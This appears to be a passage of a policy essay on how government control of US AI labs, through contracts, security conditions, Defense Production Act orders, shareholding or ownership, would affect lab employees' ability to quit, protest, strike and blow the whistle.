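In August 1946, Truman signed a law creating the civilian AEC. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power* (1946) reported that 109 natural and social scientists met at Harvard that October and unanimously opposed a military monopoly. Others also wanted civilian control, so the scientists can't take all the credit for it. But they could now testify, publish and lobby undecided legislators. Civilian control did not bring the openness many of the scientists wanted. The AEC went on making bombs, and its early leaders failed to loosen the secrecy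 rules.

### How an AI lab differs

Employees of a private AI lab have several advantages over the scientists of 1945. They can take their skills to a competitor, and they can usually talk to journalists without risking prison. Their executives can also refuse a government contract, as Anthropic's did, whereas Groves and Stimson were part of the government. AI lab employees also haven't yet had to weigh an objection against a possible end to a world war.

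A lab's work on a model also continues after the first delivery. The Army needed nothing more from most of the petition's signers, but a military that uses a commercial model wants updates, repairs and a better version next year, which employees can threaten to withhold. They would lose much of that leverage if the government had its own copy of the model and enough engineers to maintain it, as it might under proposals for an AI program like the Manhattan Project.

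The comparison is closest for OpenAI researchers with security clearances, who may know about only one part of a military project and could lose access after objecting. They can still resign and work elsewhere, but secrecy rules might leave their colleagues knowing as little about why they left as Rotblat's colleagues knew about his departure.

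## What nationalization or legal compulsion would change for lab staff

Nationalization means that a government owns or directly controls a lab. The US government has not nationalized an AI lab, but it already influences labs through contracts, export orders and security rules. Control gained through such tools, without ownership, is usually called soft nationalization. Employees could still quit under any of these arrangements, but they could lose other ways of objecting, and foreign employees could lose access to their work.

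### A scale of government control

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, predicts that US control will grow in stages. The government would first learn more about what labs are building, then gain a say over training runs and releases, and then draw the labs into classified work. A takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred, partly because it would raise constitutional questions and disputes over compensation. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, but the analysis treats this as contingency planning.

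The table sorts government control by its legal form, which largely determines what happens to employees.

| Form of control | Example | Exit | Voice | Eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | "Any lawful use" clause | Employees can quit and look for a lab with stricter terms | They can protest, except about classified details | Limits who can do classified work |
| Security conditions | Export order of June 2026 | They can quit, but secrecy may stop them from using what they know elsewhere | Secrecy limits what they can disclose | Foreign employees may lose access to the main models |
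| Defense Production Act order | Threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | They can quit, but the company cannot lawfully refuse | Managers cannot agree to cancel the work | No direct change |
| Government shareholding | Stake in the chipmaker Intel | No direct change | Officials gain a say as shareholders | No direct change |
| Ownership | No AI lab so far | They can quit, but may find no similar employer | Federal employees cannot strike | Federal jobs go mostly to citizens, but contractors can hire foreigners |

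More government control is not always worse for staff. The June export order, which cut off foreign researchers at Anthropic from its newest models, hurt them more than a government purchase of a tenth of the company would have.

### Security conditions and the cryptography pause

In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government. According to a summary by Digg, *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

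*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reported that Google had also paused its research. Two unnamed sources said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

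In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It was odd to cite this argument when they had reportedly just slowed their own research, but they may have agreed to the NSA's request and still hoped to resume soon.

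The NSA is considering going further. According to Reuters' sources, it has shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Since clearances normally go only to citizens, a lab would have to seek exemptions for its foreign cryptographers or move them to other work. One source said some of them could be barred from reading their own research if it were classified.

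Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The NSA therefore cannot simply classify a discovery that a company makes with its own money. But if employees join a team that coordinates with the agency, officials could more easily argue that the government controls the results.

Classification would also make quitting less useful. A researcher who resigns today can apply the same general skills at a rival lab, and California does not enforce most agreements that forbid this. If the government classified part of what the researcher knew, using it at a company without clearances could be a crime. Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence carries up to ten years in prison.

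AI researchers and cryptographers have expressed frustration with the pause, according to Reuters' sources, but their executives have little reason to oppose it on their behalf. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. Many employees may agree, because publishing a way to break widely used encryption could harm many people. Those who disagree can't easily seek outside support without revealing details. Staff may not know about some government interventions. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public.

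Protest has changed the NSA's position before. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after Davida and his university's leaders objected. A lab employee whose chief executive supports the restrictions would find it much harder to get them lifted.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

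Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I of the act when he threatened Anthropic in February 2026. Title I lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do routinely. It also lets the president make a company accept contracts and control how it distributes materials, services and facilities. The government used these broader powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have had few chances to define the limits of these powers.

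The government could most easily defend an order for the existing version of Claude without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It could argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract allows, and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government would be ordering a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language arguably favors the government.

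An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, though the department can direct otherwise. Some agencies believe they can demand products a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have written this power clearly into the law if it intended to grant it. The Supreme Court has also recently been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes.

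The government has a textual argument because the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could answer that training a model is expression, so forcing the company to remove the model's objections to certain uses would violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled that question.

The nearest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas Congress wrote the Defense Production Act specifically to let the government direct companies. The government would therefore have a better chance against Anthropic than it had against Apple, but probably still not a good chance if it demanded retraining.

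No court has had to decide, because the administration apparently dropped the threat in favor of the supply chain risk designation, according to Lawfare. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026, but the administration still planned to use it in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. A company that defies a valid order risks criminal penalties, so a lab would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. The government may not need to issue an order if the threat of one is enough to make a lab's executives sign.

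### Why an order to a lab does not bind its employees

The president's power to prioritize contracts and orders covers contracts "other than contracts of employment", according to Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders*, so the president can't use it to make an engineer put a job at Anthropic ahead of any other job. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, is another obstacle to any order forcing civilians to stay at work, though courts have made an exception for the military draft. In January 1944, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law letting the government assign civilians to war work, but Congress never enacted one.

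A valid order would still weaken a threat to resign. If managers cannot lawfully refuse a deal, they cannot change their decision even if half the staff threatens to leave.

Resignations could still affect whether the company can deliver. Commerce Department regulations bar a company from accepting a priority order for a date it cannot meet and require it to offer the earliest date it can. If the people who know how to retrain Claude had resigned, Anthropic could truthfully offer a date many months away.

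*The New York Times* reported in March 2016 that several Apple engineers who could have been told to write software to unlock an iPhone for the FBI said they might refuse the work or quit. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so nobody found out whether the engineers would have followed through or whether Apple could have written the software without them.

Employees would need to refuse openly, because someone who stayed and secretly did poor work to obstruct national defense could face a sabotage charge and up to ten years in prison.

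### If the government bought shares

The Cairo Review noted that in June 2026, President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. His administration had already bought nearly 10% of Intel in August 2025. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A similar stake in a lab would change little for employees, who would keep the same employer and legal rights.

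Owning a stake in a lab might even discourage the government from punishing it. If the government had owned 10% of Anthropic at its early 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a 1% fall in that valuation would have cost taxpayers $380 million, nearly twice the maximum value of the disputed Pentagon contract. But the officials who buy AI for the military do not manage the government's investments, so they might not care much about the loss.

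The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters abroad. With a similar share in an AI lab, officials could block some changes that employees had persuaded executives to make.

### Ownership and the right to strike

A president would probably need approval from Congress to take over a lab. In 1952, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The steelworkers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

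If Congress made a lab part of the government, its staff could become federal employees, who can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year and a day if they strike. Government control can restrict strikes even without ownership. President Truman seized the coal mines in 1946 under a wartime law, though private companies still owned them, and the miners stopped work that November in defiance of a court order. The Supreme Court treated them as government employees for the purposes of that order and upheld a $700,000 fine against their union.

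The best-known test of the strike ban came in August 1981, when about 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out over pay and working hours. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out, roughly two thirds of all controllers. The government barred them from working as controllers again and did not lift the ban until 1993. Their union lost its right to represent anyone. Supervisors, non-striking colleagues and military controllers kept a reduced schedule running, but staffing took about a decade to recover.

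The US air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 had scarce skills and could disrupt the whole economy, yet the government accepted years of understaffing rather than give in. It might also refuse to give in to AI researchers if it thought a concession would encourage more protests. But in 1981 it could bring in military controllers who already knew the job, and it has no comparable group of people who know how to train a frontier model.

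Federal employees can still resign, as long as the resignation is genuine. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together unless the board stepped down. If federal employees made a similar threat, government lawyers could argue that it amounted to a strike. Unions would offer them little help, because the law excludes NSA employees from collective bargaining, and in March 2025 Trump ordered an end to bargaining across much of the government, including most of the Defense and Energy Departments.

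Government ownership would improve employees' rights in one respect. The First Amendment limits how the government can punish its employees for speaking as citizens about public matters, but it doesn't stop a private company from firing a critic. A federal researcher who criticized military AI in general terms, without revealing secrets, could therefore have better constitutional protection than a Google researcher who did the same.

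### Foreign citizens at the national laboratories

Federal civil service jobs are normally open only to US citizens, so a lab that became an ordinary agency could lose much of its research staff. The government could instead own the lab and pay a contractor to run it, as it does with 16 of its 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos. Most scientists at those laboratories work for the contractor, so the federal strike ban does not apply to them, and the contractor can hire foreign citizens.

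The Energy Department reviews foreign scientists before giving them access to its laboratories, and checks people from sensitive countries more closely. Even at the nuclear weapons laboratories, much of the research is unclassified. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes classified weapons systems on networks cut off from the internet, surrounded by more open research environments. It adds that the open environments could become a weak point if AI companies move valuable models into them, since a hacker looking for trade secrets might also learn about nuclear work.

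The national laboratories therefore show that a government can own a secret research program and still let foreigners work on parts of it. A physicist can study materials without seeing a bomb design. An AI lab would be harder to divide because much of its work depends on the same few models. If the government classified the newest model, a foreign researcher could lose access to most of the lab's work.

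In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from all national laboratory sites, information and technology. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the senators wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the administration's AI program at the laboratories. The senators wrote that the laboratories had approved access for as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years, not counting permanent residents, and that vetting could not identify everyone with ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

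The senators' figure includes visitors and employees, so it does not show how many people would lose their jobs. Their argument about vetting would also apply to Chinese researchers at a nationalized AI lab, and would probably have more support there because the models would be more valuable. Whether foreign staff could stay would depend on political decisions that could change with each administration.

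### Whistleblowing about classified work

Classified work limits whom an employee can tell about a problem. An engineer who gives a company's confidential documents to a newspaper risks dismissal or a lawsuit, but leaking classified documents can lead to prison. US courts have not accepted the defense that a disclosure served the public interest. Engineers on classified work also can't discuss the details with a colleague, a lawyer or a chief executive who lacks the right clearance.

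The legal channels depend on who employs the whistleblower and what the work is:

- Most federal employees can report lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can go public if the information is not classified and no law forbids its release. Classified reports have to go to someone authorized to receive them, such as an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within an agency.
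- Employees of defense contractors have similar protection for reports to officials, managers and members of Congress, but not to the press. This law largely excludes work for intelligence agencies.
- Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

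The first two laws are broader in one respect than the catastrophe provision of California's SB 53, because they set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A lab employee who became a federal worker could therefore gain some protection. The rules for intelligence work offer much less protection to someone who objects to a lawful policy, because the definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who thought a lawful surveillance program went too far would struggle to qualify.

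Officials can also dispute whether a report qualifies. In 2019 an inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department decided it was not an urgent concern, and released it only after the dispute became public. Inspectors general may also be less willing to challenge an administration that can replace them. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

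Employees who use the proper channels still take a risk. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, reported waste and privacy problems internally in the early 2000s before contacting a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped them all in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor. An agency can also damage an employee's career by revoking their security clearance. The law forbids revoking a clearance to punish a lawful report, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have generally refused to review the security reasons an agency gives.

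### How hard the government would have to bargain

The government can't easily replace the people who build frontier models. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by LawAI, examines how quickly the government could recruit outside experts in a crisis. Most of the relevant expertise is in companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the faster hiring procedures take three to six months, and a top secret clearance with access to intelligence data can take six months to more than a year. Rules on past drug use may deter or disqualify some candidates, especially in Silicon Valley.

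Pay is another obstacle. The main federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, while standout AI researchers have earned $5 million or more. Conflict-of-interest rules may also require recruits to sell their shares or stay out of decisions that affect those shares. LawAI considers it prohibitively expensive to keep hundreds of specialists on the government payroll at competitive salaries, but a government that badly wanted them could afford it if Congress changed the pay rules. Paying 300 researchers $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 0.15% of a $1 trillion defense budget.

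A takeover could also make it easier for staff to leave. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so it would have to pay employees for their vested shares. Some who had been waiting for a public offering would have less reason to stay.

China's government has much more power over its companies than the US government does, but it too has reason to be careful with researchers. The Cairo Review points out that Chinese policy documents promise researchers better pay and freedom to move between companies and research institutes. A Chinese lab that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even if the state gave it more computing power.

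These facts suggest that employees could obtain good pay and perhaps some choice over their own projects, but could find it much harder to influence what the government does with the models. The petitioners of 1945 also had scarce skills, but secrecy divided them and most of their work was finished when they objected. In a war or severe crisis, many researchers would also want to help, and colleagues might regard resignation as desertion.

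Lab staff could become easier to replace. LawAI recommends a national reserve of AI experts with security clearances, whom the government could call up within days or weeks and who would have job protections like those of military reservists. The reserve is meant for emergencies such as a cyberattack, but officials could also use it if a lab's staff refused to work. Automation could have a similar effect by reducing the number of willing engineers a project needs.

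Successful protests could also lead to more government control. The Cairo Review predicts that if employees revolt against defense work, policymakers will look for legal tools instead of waiting for the market to solve the problem. Staff who blocked a contract at one lab might therefore prompt an order under the Defense Production Act, or rules that moved the work to cleared employees.

Employees would probably have the most leverage in the first months of a takeover, before the government had hired and cleared anyone to replace them. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A post that needed a new top secret clearance could stay empty for at least twice that long, so officials who feared losing the lead would have a strong reason to make concessions to employees.
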